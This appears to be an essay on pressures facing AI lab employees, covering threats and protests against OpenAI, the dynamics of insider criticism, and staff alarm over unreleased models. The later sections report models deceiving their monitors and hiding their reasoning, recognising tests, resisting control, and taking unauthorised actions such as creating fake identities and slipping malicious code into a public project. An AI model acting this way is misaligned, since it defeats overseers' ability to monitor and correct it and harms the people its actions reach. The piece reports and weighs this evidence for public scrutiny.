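OpenAI has faced alleged threats of violence as well as protests. In November 2025, WIRED reported that the company had locked down its San Francisco offices after receiving information that a man formerly associated with the group Stop AI might want to hurt employees. OpenAI told staff to take off their badges when they left and to avoid clothes with its logo. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and then threatening to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors said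 he was carrying an anti-AI document that named executives.

Violence of this kind is wrong and likely to help the companies. An employee told to hide her badge on the way home has a new reason to see critics as a threat and colleagues as protection. Someone who shares the critics' fears may keep quiet so that nobody associates her with the attacker. The violence also makes it easy for a company to treat peaceful protesters as a security problem.

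Peaceful pressure is harder to judge. Matthew Hornsey and his colleagues reported in 2002 that Australians took criticism of Australians much better from another Australian than from a foreigner, even when the words were identical. Lab employees may likewise take criticism better from insiders. That would help explain why so many of them welcomed a post by Coxon that repeated arguments campaigners had been making for years, and why "please quit" tends to start arguments about tone.

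Blame can also fall on the wrong people. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks angered Newport by saying what they believed about the danger, while colleagues who kept quiet escaped notice. If researchers who speak honestly get most of the blame, staying silent is the sensible career choice. Campaigners who want more insiders to speak would do better to thank those who do and direct their anger at executives' decisions.

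Protest may still sway people who are undecided. A student with three job offers has no shares to protect or colleagues to defend, and a hunger striker outside a lab's office could make her ask why he is protesting. Recruiters would notice if enough candidates asked about it. No one seems to have measured how protests affect candidates, though a survey of people who turn down lab jobs could do so fairly easily.

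### What staff say about the models they are testing

For people working on the newest systems, the most persistent pressure may come from the work itself. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested and reason about it, and that this had become "just a daily fact" of working with them. In a test of hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. They included attempts to create fake identities and slip malicious code into a public software project, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The same article, published in August, quotes an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after the Hugging Face attack.

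In September, Isaac and Conger reported in The New York Times that researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google reacted to Coxon's resignation much as Anthropic's staff did in their group chat. Two people who attended OpenAI's staff meeting that week said Altman hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the industry had widely recognised safety standards. The messages are good evidence that the conversations took place, but they can't show how many people agreed.

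On 24 November, Axios published a report, based on more than two dozen sources, about models that OpenAI and Anthropic had built but not released. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Axios also reported that staff had found the systems difficult or impossible to control in some tests. One researcher said that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully".

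Some of the sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which the companies would offer the models' abilities only through business, scientific and mathematical products. Under either arrangement, the labs would keep using the models themselves.

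Employees also told Axios they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety and no longer understood how serious the risks were, according to *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* (Tom's Hardware). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

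Anonymous sources have good reasons to hide their names, because the law gives them little protection and many have a lot of money at stake. But readers can't tell whether an anonymous source runs the tests or only heard about them from someone else, so it helps to compare anonymous claims with what people have said under their own names.

| Subject | On the record | Anonymous |
| --- | --- | --- |
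| Monitoring | Jakub Pachocki says reading models' reasoning is becoming less dependable | Unreleased models mislead the people monitoring them |
| Control | Marks says there is no reliable way to align these systems | Some systems were at times impossible to control in tests |
| Slowing down | More than 1,300 staff asked for the means to slow AI research | Some want all new training to stop |
| Executives | Coxon said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors | Executives are out of touch and may choose profit |

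The claims about monitoring are the best supported, because OpenAI's chief scientist has described much the same problem. The claim that staff couldn't control some systems is more serious, but it rests on unnamed people's descriptions of tests that no outsider has seen. "Impossible to control" could mean that a model kept breaking a minor rule or that engineers had to cut the power. The complaint about executives has the least on-the-record support from current employees, though they also have the most to lose by making it. Kokotajlo said something similar about OpenAI's leaders, but only after he had left.

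Some of this should eventually become easier to check. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. That can include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke the behaviour, so a company could argue that much of what Axios described didn't count. An employee on a safety team who thought the company was applying the exception too broadly could report it with legal protection.

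Representative Greg Casar said in response to the article that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Democrats will control the House from January, so its committees could call the employees to testify. A subpoena would help those who are afraid to volunteer, because a confidentiality agreement generally can't excuse a witness from answering Congress. A committee could also hear the technical details in private and ask each witness whether they had run the tests themselves.
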